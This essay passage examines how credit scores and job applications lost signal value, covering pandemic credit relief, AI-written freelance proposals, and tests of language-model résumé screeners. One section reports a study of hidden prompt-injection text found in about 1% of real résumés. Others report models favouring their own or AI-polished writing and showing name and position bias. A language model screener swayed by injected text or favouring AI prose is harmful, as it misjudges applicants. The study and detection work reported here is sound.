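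Lenders responded to the higher scores, which came from a change in record-keeping, by raising card limits. Between the end of 2019 and early 2024, the average student borrower's total card limit rose from $12,000 to $14,000, while the average for people without student loans rose only from $13,400 to $13,600. The increase was larger for borrowers with an old default on file, especially those whose scores were otherwise good.

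### The missed payments reappear

In the autumn of 2024, credit reports showed less than 1% of student debt as seriously late. The New York Fed combined these reports with Education Department figures and estimated that 15.6% was more than 30 days late, a little above the pre-pandemic high of 14.8%. About 9.7 million people owed more than $250 billion in late debt that their credit reports did not show as late.

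The New York Fed used records from 2016 to 2019 to estimate how far each borrower's score would fall once a student loan appeared as 90 days late. Its *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) gives the actual falls for the first quarter of 2025.

| Score beforehand | Expected fall (points) | Actual average fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 87 | 74 |
| 620 to 719 | 143 to 165 | 140 |
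| 720 and above | 165 to 171 | 177 |

Of the 5.6 million borrowers whose credit reports newly showed them as late on payments, 2.4 million had scores of 620 or more, and many of them would have qualified for a new credit card or car loan a few months earlier. More than 2.2 million people lost over 100 points.

Credit scores treated a missed student loan payment in 2025 much as they had in 2018, but it may have meant something different. FICO's *Student loan borrowers at risk of delinquency when payments resume*, written before the on-ramp began, suggested that people short of money might skip their student loan payments first, partly because doing so wouldn't hurt their scores. If they did, this was the only part of the episode in which borrowers were responding to the score. Nobody has measured how many borrowers did this.

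A federal student loan goes into default after 270 days without payment. About 1 million borrowers defaulted in the last quarter of 2025 and another 2.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to the New York Fed's *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026). Only about a quarter of these borrowers had been late or in default in 2019, and nearly half had no student loan or no payment due that year. So the late-payment and default marks erased from credit reports in 2020 and 2022 can't have hidden the risk in most of these cases. The larger gap in the reports was that they left out missed payments for a year after the pause ended.

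Even with that gap, these borrowers already had low scores. Their average was 567 in the third quarter of 2024, before any of the missed payments appeared, and it fell to 476 by the end of 2025. In early 2026, 56% of those with a credit card were also behind on a card, and nearly 40% of those with a car loan were behind on it. The New York Fed's chart follows these recent defaulters back to 2019. American Banker's *Late student-loan payments are rising. Is a domino effect coming?* gives the 2019 figures as 37% and 29%, but takes them to describe people who defaulted that year. More than a third of the cardholders among the recent defaulters were therefore already behind on a card before the pandemic, and a score could reflect that without any student loan data.

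Scores have since fallen part of the way back. The share of people below 620 rose from 18.5% in mid-2024 to 20.0% in September 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). The College Investor reports that the rate at which student debt became seriously late was 7.83% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 12.88% a year earlier. But about 7 million borrowers had enrolled in SAVE, a repayment plan that lawsuits halted, and very few of them had started paying again by May 2026, so their credit reports may still make them look more likely to repay than they are.

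### Did the same score come to mean more risk?

Credit scores had inflated if a person with a score of 700 in 2022 was a worse risk than a person with the same score in 2018. The most direct evidence of this comes from *More Consumers Migrating to Higher Credit Scores Since Beginning of Pandemic*, in which the credit bureau TransUnion examined people who had recently moved up to a higher score and then opened a new account. They fell behind on credit cards and personal loans about as often as people with scores 25 points lower had before the pandemic. For car loans, the gap was 10 points. TransUnion part-owns VantageScore, FICO's main rival, so it has little reason to criticize credit scores, but it also sells the extra data it recommends as a remedy.

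The relief probably accounts for less than the full 25 points. The comparison group borrowed in 2017 and 2018, and prices rose sharply after 2021, so people whose scores had never moved may also have done worse than before.

Sánchez and Mori (2023), in *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise*, found something similar among people whose credit scores had risen from below 600 to above 600. Before the pandemic, this group's rate of late card payments had moved closely with everyone else's. Afterwards it rose more than everyone else's and stayed higher. Sánchez and Mori call this result suggestive, which seems about right because they compared the group with the whole population, not with other people who had the same scores.

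The scoring companies reply that a score was never meant to correspond to a fixed default rate. FICO counts how many people at each score pay satisfactorily for every one who falls 90 days behind within a year. FICO says these odds improved early in the pandemic and then moved back towards their earlier level, which is a change in calibration, but that the rank-ordering held because high scorers stayed much safer than low scorers throughout. VantageScore's *The Dangerous Myth of "Credit Score Inflation"* (2023) adds that people scored in September 2020 defaulted less over the next two years than people with the same scores in 2017 or 2018.

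VantageScore's comparison is a poor test of inflation because its two years ended in September 2022, when relief was still holding defaults down. A paused student loan couldn't count as a default even if the borrower would have defaulted without the pause, so the relief had altered the label as well as the features. As with the 4.6% in the invented example, the score looks fine because the check comes too early. A TransUnion study described in CUInsight's *18.7 million U.S. consumers in financial hardship programs experienced an increase* has the same problem. Among people in relief programmes whose scores had risen, 4.8% to 4.9% were late on new cards after six months, against 5.1% of everybody else, but they had opened those cards in late 2020, when relief was also in place.

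FICO's argument is sounder, but it doesn't contradict TransUnion's finding. FICO illustrates rank-ordering with pools of people scoring 640, 700 and 760. If some of the people at 700 behave like people at 675, the pool at 700 will still repay more reliably than the pool at 640. But a lender choosing between two applicants at 700 can still pick the riskier one.

Driscoll and colleagues, who provide the best independent figures, found that the share of subprime borrowers' car debt at least 30 days late rose from 12% at the end of 2019 to 15.2% in the third quarter of 2023. They then recalculated the 2023 rates as if everyone had kept their score from the end of 2019.

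| Score band | Car loans, recent scores | Car loans, 2019 scores | Cards, recent scores | Cards, 2019 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 15.2% | 10.4% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| 620 to 719 | 2.6% | 2.5% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| 720 and above | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

A score below 620 did come to mean more risk, largely because many of the safer borrowers had moved above 620. Simple score inflation would not explain this, because if the people who moved up had been no safer than the rest, their leaving would not have raised the risk among those who remained.

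The table also allows a rough test of whether the changes in scores carried real information. With 2019 scores, the subprime band contains 24% of car debt and about 72% of late car debt. With recent scores, it contains only 17% of car debt but about 74% of late car debt. This shows that much of the movement in scores was genuine. It can't show that scores were as accurate as they had been in 2019, because a score from the previous year ought to predict late payment better than one that is nearly four years old, even if relief had made it less reliable.

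Rising defaults had other causes too. *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) points to heavier card debt, looser lending standards and car payments that grew by nearly 30% between 2020 and 2023. In *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, blames lenders for taking on more risk. That explanation overlaps with score inflation, because a lender that trusts an inflated score takes on more risk without meaning to. Some lenders anticipated this problem. An executive at the bank Citizens said that scores "were artificially inflated" and that the bank had begun to rely on them less, according to Fox Business' *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble*.

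On this evidence, scores still broadly ranked borrowers by risk, but they probably overstated the creditworthiness of many people whose scores had risen. An error of 10 to 25 points is small next to the 103-point rise, and it matters most to lenders with a strict cutoff.

### Scores built on newer data

VantageScore released VantageScore 5.0 in July 2026. *VantageScore 5.0 launches as new tri-bureau credit score* (Wolak, 2026) reports that the company trained the model on data from after 2020 and claims it predicts up to 9% better on car loans and unsecured credit. The claim compares it with VantageScore 3.0, which is two versions older, rather than with VantageScore 4.0 or a FICO score.

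Newer data won't necessarily fill the gap in the records. If VantageScore followed borrowers for two years, as it did in its 2023 comparison, the latest credit reports it could have used as input were from mid-2024, before late federal student loans reappeared on them. The model could have learned how borrowers behaved after the relief ended, but from reports that still left out their missed student loan payments.

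The main contest in mortgages is between two slightly older models, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO Score 10T. Both use trended data, which includes a person's past balances and payments as well as the latest figures. On 1 July 2026 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published 10T scores for millions of past mortgages, and within a week the actuarial firm Milliman had compared the two models on 46 million loans. *Analysis of FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0 predictive power* (Glowacki, Huff and Nunez-Magana, 2026) states that FICO commissioned the work.

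One of Milliman's measures was the K-S statistic, which works much like Durand's efficiency index from 1941. It is the largest gap that any cutoff achieves between the percentage of defaulters it rejects and the percentage of repayers it rejects. For example, a cutoff that rejects 60% of the people who default and 20% of those who repay has a gap of 40 points. According to FICO's *The GSE Data Is Public*, 10T beat VantageScore 4.0 on this measure by about 5% outside the pandemic years, by over 6% in all years together, and by over 8% on the newest loans. These percentages are relative, so a 5% advantage would turn a gap of 40 points into 42.

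In *Five Fatal Flaws*, VantageScore accuses a Milliman study of leaving out the stressed pandemic period, in which it says its own model does best. FICO's figure for all years includes that period. In *Increasing Mortgage Access for the Creditworthy* (2026), VantageScore also objects that the comparison ignores creditworthy people whom only its model can score. Data on past mortgages can't settle that objection, because it is about access to credit.

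A report with the opposite slant, Prosperity Now's *From Scores to Signals*, compares VantageScore 4.0 with Classic FICO, the older score that lenders had used to approve these mortgages. The nonprofit calls its analysis independent, but VantageScore hosts the report. Both scores ranked borrowers in the right order of risk from 2020 to 2022. Among Freddie Mac loans from those years, the tenth of borrowers that VantageScore ranked riskiest defaulted 19.6 times as often as the tenth it ranked safest. For Classic FICO, the ratio was 13.9.

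This comparison is unfair to Classic FICO. The two mortgage companies generally required a Classic FICO score of at least 620, so the range of that score is restricted, as it is for a job test evaluated only on the people hired with it. Milliman's comparison mostly avoids this problem, because lenders had used neither 10T nor VantageScore 4.0 to approve the loans. FICO also cites government documents in which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, after their own tests, recommended 10T and advised against VantageScore 4.0. The evidence favours 10T on mortgages by a modest margin, but neither comparison includes VantageScore 5.0.

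Pandemic forbearance also affected which loans count as defaults in these mortgage files. Milliman's *Cracking the tape* (2026) argues that it raised the recorded default rate, because people who paused their payments appear in the files as 90 days late. Prosperity Now writes that forbearance hid defaults, but Milliman's reading fits the data better, since default rates in its sample were much lower without the affected loans. The same paused mortgage could thus count as current on a credit report and as a default in the files that analysts use to test credit scores.

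FICO and VantageScore often rate the same person differently. Milliman found a correlation of 0.85 between FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, and only 52% of borrowers would fall in the same pricing band under both. VantageScore reasonably objects that each score should have its own pricing table. Separate tables would correct an average difference between the scores, but not differences in how they rate particular people.

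Those disagreements matter because, according to FICO, the mortgage companies' regulator now lets lenders choose between the two scores loan by loan. Suppose each score is right on average but has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. A lender that always submits the higher score will overstate its borrowers' scores by an average of 20/√π, or about 11 points. FICO has a commercial reason to raise this concern, but the arithmetic holds whichever score is better. This overstatement would be a true Goodhart effect, unlike the errors that payment relief introduced.

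## Job applications written by AI, 2022 to 2026

Pandemic relief raised people's credit scores even though they had done nothing to earn the increase. Job applicants have more control over what employers see, because they write most of the application themselves. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they have been able to produce one in seconds. Whether employers can still learn anything from an application depends on what made applications informative before.

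The economist Michael Spence gave one answer in 1973. Spence argued that education can tell employers who is able even if it teaches nothing, as long as it costs less able people more to get. The same goes for a cover letter. Suppose a tailored letter improves an applicant's prospects by an amount worth £50 to them. A strong applicant quickly sees what the job involves and can write the letter with £30 worth of time and effort, while a weak applicant would need £80 worth. Only strong applicants will bother, so an employer can trust the letter without learning anything from its contents. In general, a letter separates the two groups if

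cost to a strong applicant < gain from sending it < cost to a weak applicant.

If a language model cuts both costs by 90%, to £3 and £8, weak applicants still pay more, but £8 is well below £50, so everyone sends a letter. This is a more extreme case than the tailored-letter example, in which letters lost only some of their value as evidence.

### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where people hire freelancers for one-off jobs. Each applicant sends a short written proposal and a bid, the price they would charge. The study covers 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Human employers read the proposals and decided whom to hire.

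To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model mark each proposal from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five asked whether the applicant had engaged with this particular job, for example by showing that they understood its goal. Four covered general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. The five job questions counted double, and a proposal got zero on all of them if it was almost identical to another from the same worker. The total ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's marks were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' marks were to each other.

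Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between opening the job post and sending the application. Before ChatGPT, the effort that a proposal signaled averaged only about a minute and a half. Still, people who took longer wrote more tailored proposals, and the same worker's proposals also tended to be more tailored when the worker spent longer on them.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
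|---|---|---|
| What one standard deviation more tailoring was worth to employers, as a cut in the bid | $26 | $15 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star completed job, per point of tailoring | 1.7 points | 0.0 points |
| Rise in the same chance when time spent doubles | 3.5 points | 3.2 points |
| What one standard deviation better reputation was worth to employers | $28 | $46 |

Before ChatGPT, an applicant whose proposal was one standard deviation more tailored was as likely to get the job as one who bid $26 less. Employers had good reason to care about tailoring, because hired workers with more tailored proposals more often finished the job with a five-star rating. Effort accounted for much of that link, which shrank by about 40% once Galdin and Silbert controlled for the time each worker had spent.

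By 2024 the link between tailoring and completed work had disappeared. The later estimate is based on only 1,659 hires, but it is precise enough to rule out an effect of more than about half a point per point of tailoring, compared with 1.7 before. Time spent on a proposal still predicted good work almost as well as it used to, but employers couldn't see that time and could no longer infer it from the proposal. In April 2023 the website had added a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with the tool scored an average of 11.9 for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and those that took longer were less tailored than the rest.

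Employers began to give less weight to tailoring soon after ChatGPT came out, although the website didn't tell them which proposals its tool had written. Three extra points of tailoring once raised an applicant's chance of getting the job by 30–40%, but raised it by only about 10% after the website added its own tool. Employers still valued tailoring at $15 in 2024, even though it no longer predicted how the job would turn out. They may have been slow to adjust, or they may find tailored proposals easier to read.

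### The simulated loss of able workers

The study's best-known result is that without written signals, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert fitted an economic model to the market before ChatGPT, then removed written proposals from it, so that employers had only bids and workers' visible characteristics to go on. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly cites the 19% as direct evidence from the platform's data.

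Freelancer.com doesn't record ability either. The model infers it from each worker's bid and effort, assuming that more able workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. More able workers in the model also tend to have higher costs of doing the job, so they lose out when employers choose mainly on price. Employers are slightly better off, because lower pay more than makes up for weaker hires.

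The real market had not reached that point by 2024, since tailoring still had some value. The platform's job completion rate after ChatGPT was 99% of its earlier level, which is evidence against a large fall in the ability of the people hired, although chatbots may have hidden such a fall by helping weaker coders finish their work. Tailoring was no longer linked to results, which is good evidence that a signal broke, but the 19% and 14% figures are estimates of what would happen if it broke completely and nothing else changed.

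### Writing help that left employers satisfied

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) studied 480,948 people who joined a large online labour market in June and July 2021. A randomly chosen half got software that underlined mistakes and suggested corrections in their profile, which serves as a résumé on the site.

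Of the approved workers without this help, 3.1% found work in their first month. The help raised that rate by 8%, with a confidence interval of 3% to 13%. The workers who got it didn't apply for more jobs or ask for more money, so the extra hiring came from how employers reacted to their profiles. Employers gave both groups an average private rating of 8.8 out of 10. The helped workers' ratings should have been lower if good writing had been a signal of ability and the software had faked it.

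van Inwegen and colleagues explain this with what they call the "clarity view", in which good writing helps employers see abilities that the applicant really has. Take 50 strong workers who can produce $30 an hour and 50 weak ones who can produce $10. Suppose only 20 of the strong workers write clearly enough for an employer to recognise them. The other 80 look alike, and their average output is $17.50. If writing help lets 35 strong workers show what they can do, employers recognise more good people, and the average among the remaining 65 falls to about $14.60. Employers pay each person what they expect them to produce, so nobody is disappointed. Weak workers lose, because fewer strong ones are left in the group they get lumped in with.

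The ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because employers may have hired some moderately worse workers without a detectable drop in the average. Hiring rose by 8%, so only about 7% of the hired workers in the assisted group got their jobs because of the software. Ratings had a standard deviation of 2.34 points. If those extra workers had been half a standard deviation worse than the others, the group's average would have dropped by only 0.09 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.14. The paper's introduction gives a much smaller figure for the difference the experiment could detect, but a later calculation in the paper rules out only extra hires who were about a full standard deviation worse.

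### Correcting an application and writing one

Both studies could still be right, because they tested very different kinds of help. The clarity view assumes that weak workers can't produce a convincing résumé however easy writing becomes. This is plausible for a spelling and grammar checker, which corrects what the applicant has already written, but much less so for a language model that reads the job post and writes a proposal to match, since the model can supply the understanding that a weak applicant lacks.

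The text also had a different purpose in each market. People in the 2021 experiment used one profile for every application, so it couldn't show much interest in any particular job. Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, employers paid for tailoring but placed no measurable value on the qualities covered by the study's general quality questions, which included clear English. If correct English was a weak sign of ability to begin with, correcting applicants' English wouldn't remove much information.

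Scale also matters. The 2021 experiment helped half of the newcomers for about a month, and they competed with established workers whose profiles hadn't changed, so employers had no reason to become suspicious of good writing in general. On Freelancer.com, everyone could use a language model, and employers had time to learn how useful a tailored proposal still was for judging applicants.

A convincing test would give a random group of applicants a tool that writes whole tailored applications, then follow enough of the resulting hires to measure how well the extra hires perform. Until someone runs this test, the Freelancer.com results are the better guide to the effects of language models. Van Inwegen and colleagues expected similar effects, predicting in their conclusion that writing assistance would likely "ruin" writing as a signal.

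### Language models as readers

Employers on Freelancer.com received an average of 29 applications per job before ChatGPT's release and 63 afterwards. With that many to read, employers have a reason to use software, which is often a language model too.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether language models that screen résumés favour their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. A model wrote a new opening summary for each résumé without access to the original summary, then compared the two and picked the stronger. After adjustment for length, tone and other features of the text, the larger models still picked their own summary more often than the human one, by 67 to 82 percentage points. The gap for GPT-4o was 82 points, which means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time and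 the human one about 9%.

It is less clear that the models favoured their own summaries in particular, because a preference for any polished, AI-written summary would give the same result. Comparing one model's summaries with another's is a better test, and the effect there was much weaker. After the adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of the other two models by 12 to 16 points, Llama 3.3 showed little preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. When Xu and colleagues used human judgements of quality instead of adjusting for text features, none of the preferences between models was statistically significant.

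The study also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each round, a model chose four finalists from ten résumés: five people's originals and a copy of each with a summary written by that model. The copies were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The résumés are real, but no employer screens a pool in which everyone appears twice, so these figures don't predict how many people would lose out in practice.

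Xu and colleagues reduced the gap with two remedies. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a summary cut the gap from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 for Llama 3.3. Having GPT-4o vote alongside two very small models cut its gap to 30. Most of that reduction would have occurred even if the other two voters had chosen at random, which would have halved the gap to 41 points but also halved GPT-4o's ability to favour a summary for good reasons. An employer who adopts this remedy should therefore check that the panel still picks the better candidate.

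Pagan and colleagues studied what happens when all applicants use AI, but different models. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine of those models then scored the applications. When the scoring models could also see the CV, the effects were small, and the most favoured writing models gained an average of only 0.12 points on a ten-point scale.

Small differences in score can still change who gets through. For each job, Pagan and colleagues gave letters by one writer to the 25 candidates whom a model rated highest on their CVs alone, and letters by another writer to the other 25. The stronger group lost the most places when its letters came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and the other group's came from DeepSeek V3.2. This pushed an extra 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates out of the top half. About two of the 25 dropped out even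 when everyone used the same writer, because adding letters shifted the scores, so the extra loss is about as large as the ordinary noise. In a real pool, the strong candidates would rarely all use the worst tool. The researchers also matched real CVs to real vacancies themselves, so the candidates hadn't chosen these jobs.

The study also offers an explanation for the preferences. When the models were given only the letter, they rewarded similarity to the job advertisement more than any other feature. Human employers on Freelancer.com used to value a similar feature but had begun to discount it by 2024. A language model that rewards a letter for matching the advertisement still relies on a signal that any other language model can now produce easily.

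In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, for *Humanless Resources?*, published that July. It set up ten identical job listings and sent the same CV to each under different test names. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores, and on Talenteria the difference could be large enough to decide whether an applicant was interviewed or rejected. Both also scored generic CVs from ChatGPT above human-written ones. The ChatGPT CVs reused language from the job description but contained less information than the human-written ones and named no employers or universities. The test covered only two kinds of job, too few to tell how often this happens.

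### Hidden text in résumés

Some applicants add text to their résumés that software reads but people can't see. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment-software company, and found hidden text in about 1% of them. The share jumped in 2024 and has since fallen slightly, but the number of such résumés has kept growing along with the number of applications.

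More than 90% of the hidden passages gave the software no instructions. They were mostly keywords, such as lists of skills, or other professional content, some of it invented. This suggests that many of these applicants were targeting keyword-matching software, which is older than language models. HireEZ has some interest in the problem because it now uses the study's detection methods in its products, but the 1% figure is not very alarming.

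Hiding text in an application is plainly gaming. Openly using AI to write one is far more common, and it is less clear whether that counts as gaming. On Freelancer.com, 14% of applications after ChatGPT's release were written with the site's own AI writing tool, not counting those written with ChatGPT itself.

### Can a language model pick the better résumé?

Most tests of screening software compare its choices with recruiters' choices, which may be wrong. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building pairs of résumés in which one was deliberately made more qualified. For each of 186 real job descriptions, they generated a résumé that met the requirements exactly, then made other versions by removing one to three required qualifications or adding one to three preferred ones. They gave a model two versions and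 let it pick one or decline to choose.

The table shows how often five of the nine models picked the better résumé. Where there are two figures, they are for résumés generated by two different models.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart | Share of errors in which it picked the worse résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 10% |
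| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 65% |

Llama 3.3 70B seems worse than a coin toss on the closest pairs, but the last column shows that nearly all its errors were refusals to choose. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B chose more readily and was often wrong. The larger model would be much safer to use if the employer sent undecided pairs to a person, but that protection is lost if the employer forces the software to rank everybody.

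Castleman and colleagues repeated the software-engineering test with real, anonymised résumés from a Reddit forum. The models' accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points, with GPT-5 dropping from 94% to 87%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and larger and newer ones generally did better, so the latest models may well make fewer mistakes.

The researchers also tested pairs with equal qualifications that differed only in a name or another sign of race or gender. A good screener should decline to choose, but most of the models picked one in more than 10% of these pairs. When forced to choose, the models tended to pick white men least often, although GPT-5 chose nearly evenly.

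How an employer asks a model to assess a résumé can matter as much as the choice of model. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and gave them to four publicly downloadable models. Scores out of 100 reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, but that model still shortlisted the résumé every time.

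All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When it came first, two models, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time. A recruiter can guard against this by running each comparison in both orders and distrusting any answer that changes. A fixed pass mark is harder to choose, because Roy and colleagues found that the score that best matched each model's own pass-or-fail decisions ranged from 53 to 73.

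In both studies, "better" means having more of the qualifications in the job description. These are sensible tests, because a screening model has to recognise those qualifications, but a perfect result would show only that the model reads résumés correctly. It wouldn't show that the qualifications are real, which matters more now that a chatbot can add them. It also wouldn't show that they predict good work. Years of experience, for instance, barely predicted job performance in Sackett and colleagues' revised figures.

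### Track records, interviews and work tests

As employers on Freelancer.com could learn less from a tailored proposal, they gave much more weight to a worker's reputation, which comes mostly from past jobs on the site. In 2024, reputation still predicted five-star work nearly as well as before. It is harder to fake than a proposal because a language model can't give someone a history of completed jobs.

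The change hurts workers who have never had a job on the site. Before ChatGPT, they could stand out by writing a good proposal. In the period after ChatGPT, they made up 84% of the workers who applied and sent 21% of the applications. Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so an employer who relies on those characteristics will miss most of what proposals used to reveal.

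The website could instead show employers how long each applicant spent on the job post, since this still predicts good work. The measure would probably soon fail as Goodhart described, because applicants would learn to leave the page open while they did something else.

Structured interviews, job knowledge tests and work samples look more promising, as they were among the better predictors in Sackett and colleagues' figures. However, these figures come from studies that predate ChatGPT, and most such studies tested current employees, who had little reason to get outside help. The figures therefore measure how well the methods work when people give their own answers, not when an applicant is alone at home with a chatbot.

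Take-home work tests are the most exposed to AI use. Suppose half the variance in a test's scores comes from skill and half from luck, and the scores have a correlation of 0.33 with performance, Sackett and colleagues' figure for work samples. If chatbots help weak applicants most and halve the spread in the part that comes from skill, while the part that comes from luck stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.21. The test would still help predict performance, but less than many employers think. If the job involves working with AI, an employer may prefer to let applicants use it, but the test then has to be hard enough to separate good users of AI from bad ones.

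In AI interviews, scoring the answers is riskier than asking the questions. Software can easily ask everyone the same questions, which is a large part of what makes an interview structured. But a language model that gives identical CVs different marks, or changes its choice when two CVs swap places, could be just as inconsistent with interview transcripts. The phone interview that gave English scores to people speaking German or Chinese shows how badly automated scoring can go wrong. Privacy International also reports significant limitations in Talenteria's AI video interviews, but nobody employed the investigation's test candidates, so it can't show whether the interview scores predict job performance.

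Spence's condition is a useful check on any replacement. Supervised tests and in-person interviews with follow-up questions are still much harder for weak applicants to pass than for strong ones, so there is good reason to expect them to keep working. But they take up the employer's time, and an employer with hundreds of applicants still needs a quicker way to decide whom to test or interview.

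## How divergence is detected

Employers on Freelancer.com still paid more for tailored proposals in 2024, after tailoring had stopped predicting good work. An employer who hires only a few people a year has little chance of noticing such a change. Lenders can notice more easily because they score thousands of people in the same way and eventually learn who repaid. They have two standard checks, comparing new applicants with the training population and predicted defaults with actual ones.

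### The population stability index

The population stability index measures how far the mix of applicants has moved since the lender built its score. It is the most widely used check of its kind, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The lender divides the training population into bands by score, or by the value of one feature, and records each band's share, q. Later it works out each band's share of recent applicants, P, and adds up over all the bands:

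index = Σ (P − q) × ln(P / q).

| Score band | Share at development | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Second | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

By the usual rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. The applicants in the table show a small change.

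The index needs only application files, so a lender can calculate it every month. It doesn't show whether the change is good or bad. If the same shares had moved towards the lowest scores, the index would still be 0.135.

The thresholds also don't account for how many people the lender has scored. With 100 applicants in ten equal bands, chance alone pushes the index above 0.1 roughly a third of the time. With 10,000 applicants in five bands, chance rarely pushes it above 0.001. Ordinary significance tests do account for sample size, but they flag trivial changes when the sample is large. In one example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5% among 100,000 customers, and a standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%. The researchers suggest also reporting the overlap, which is calculated by taking the smaller of the two shares in each band and adding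 them up. The overlap in the table is 85%, which a manager can understand without any statistics.

Other alarms are false because a feature changes while borrowers' risk does not. Suppose a score counts recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk, and a new lender checks everybody's file for a marketing campaign. Every file gains an enquiry and the index jumps. If one feature shifts towards higher risk and another towards lower risk, the changes can also cancel out and leave the average predicted risk the same, so du Pisanie and colleagues advise checking features as well as the overall prediction.

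The most serious gap is conditional shift. The table uses the hypothetical pool of loan applicants introduced at the start, which changed when a lender advertised in a new city and again when a large employer closed.

| | New city | Employer closes |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a late payment | 20% → 50% | 20% → 20% |
| Default rate with a clean file | 5% → 5% | 5% → 10% |
| Overall default rate | 8% → 12.5% | 8% → 12% |
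| Stability index | 0.42 | 0 |
| Score still right about each group? | Yes | No |

The index can be high when a score still works. It can also be zero when a score has failed, because every term in the sum is zero if P equals q in every band, however much repayment has changed.

Gaming is easier to detect because people who game a score change their features. When the share of applications with a tailored letter rose from 50% to 85%, an index for that feature would have reached 0.61. But it would have reached the same value in the coursework case, where nobody was responding to an employer. The index also would not have detected that the lender had stopped phoning employers, since the same people kept applying.

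### Back-testing by cohort

To back-test a model, the lender takes a cohort (all the loans it made in some period), waits until the label is complete, and compares the predicted and actual default rates in each score band. This detects a conditional shift among borrowers, whether the cause was a closed factory, a dropped check or a faked feature.

Detecting a gap between predicted and actual defaults takes a fair number of loans. If a lender makes 100 loans with an average predicted risk of 5%, it expects five defaults, but anything from one to nine would be unremarkable. With 1,000 loans it expects 50, and chance would rarely produce more than 64. Real results vary more than this because a recession or a business closure hits many borrowers at once.

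The bigger drawback is that a default label takes a year or more to complete, and the lender keeps using the score in the meantime. With the 24-month label from the subprime study, nobody could have finished testing the 2006 loans until 2008.

Lenders can shorten the wait by comparing cohorts at the same age. This table gives invented figures for the share of loans that had gone bad by late 2026.

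| Loans made in | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.0% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Early 2025 | 1.1% | 2.5% | not yet known |
| Early 2026 | 2.0% | not yet known | not yet known |

The 2026 loans have gone bad at twice the rate of the 2024 loans at the same age. If the final figure is again five times the six-month figure, 10% of them will go bad. But the six-month figure is itself a proxy, and the ratio can change. For example, a payment holiday in the first six months would make a bad cohort look good until the holiday ended.

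Back-testing can't correct a poor label. A hiring model trained on "was hired" will pass a back-test as long as recruiters keep their old habits. A lender whose high interest rates caused half of its defaults would also pass if its predictions were perfectly calibrated. In lending, the test covers only people who got a loan, so it doesn't show whether the score is still right about applicants the lender rejected.

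Lenders vary in how often they do any of this. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) reports interviews with people who build credit scores in Kenya. A data scientist at a large bank described customers who had learned that busier accounts earned higher loan limits. The bank responded by weighting its internal score at only 15% and credit bureau data at 85%. An interviewee at another lender preferred relying on basic assumptions about borrowers' psychology to updating the model regularly.

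### Why applications alone can't reveal a conditional shift

Lenders can't avoid the year-long wait by looking for an earlier warning in the applications. Hand and Henley's objection to reject inference applies here too. The same applications could come from people who still default at the old rate or from people who now default twice as often, and lenders can't tell which from the files.

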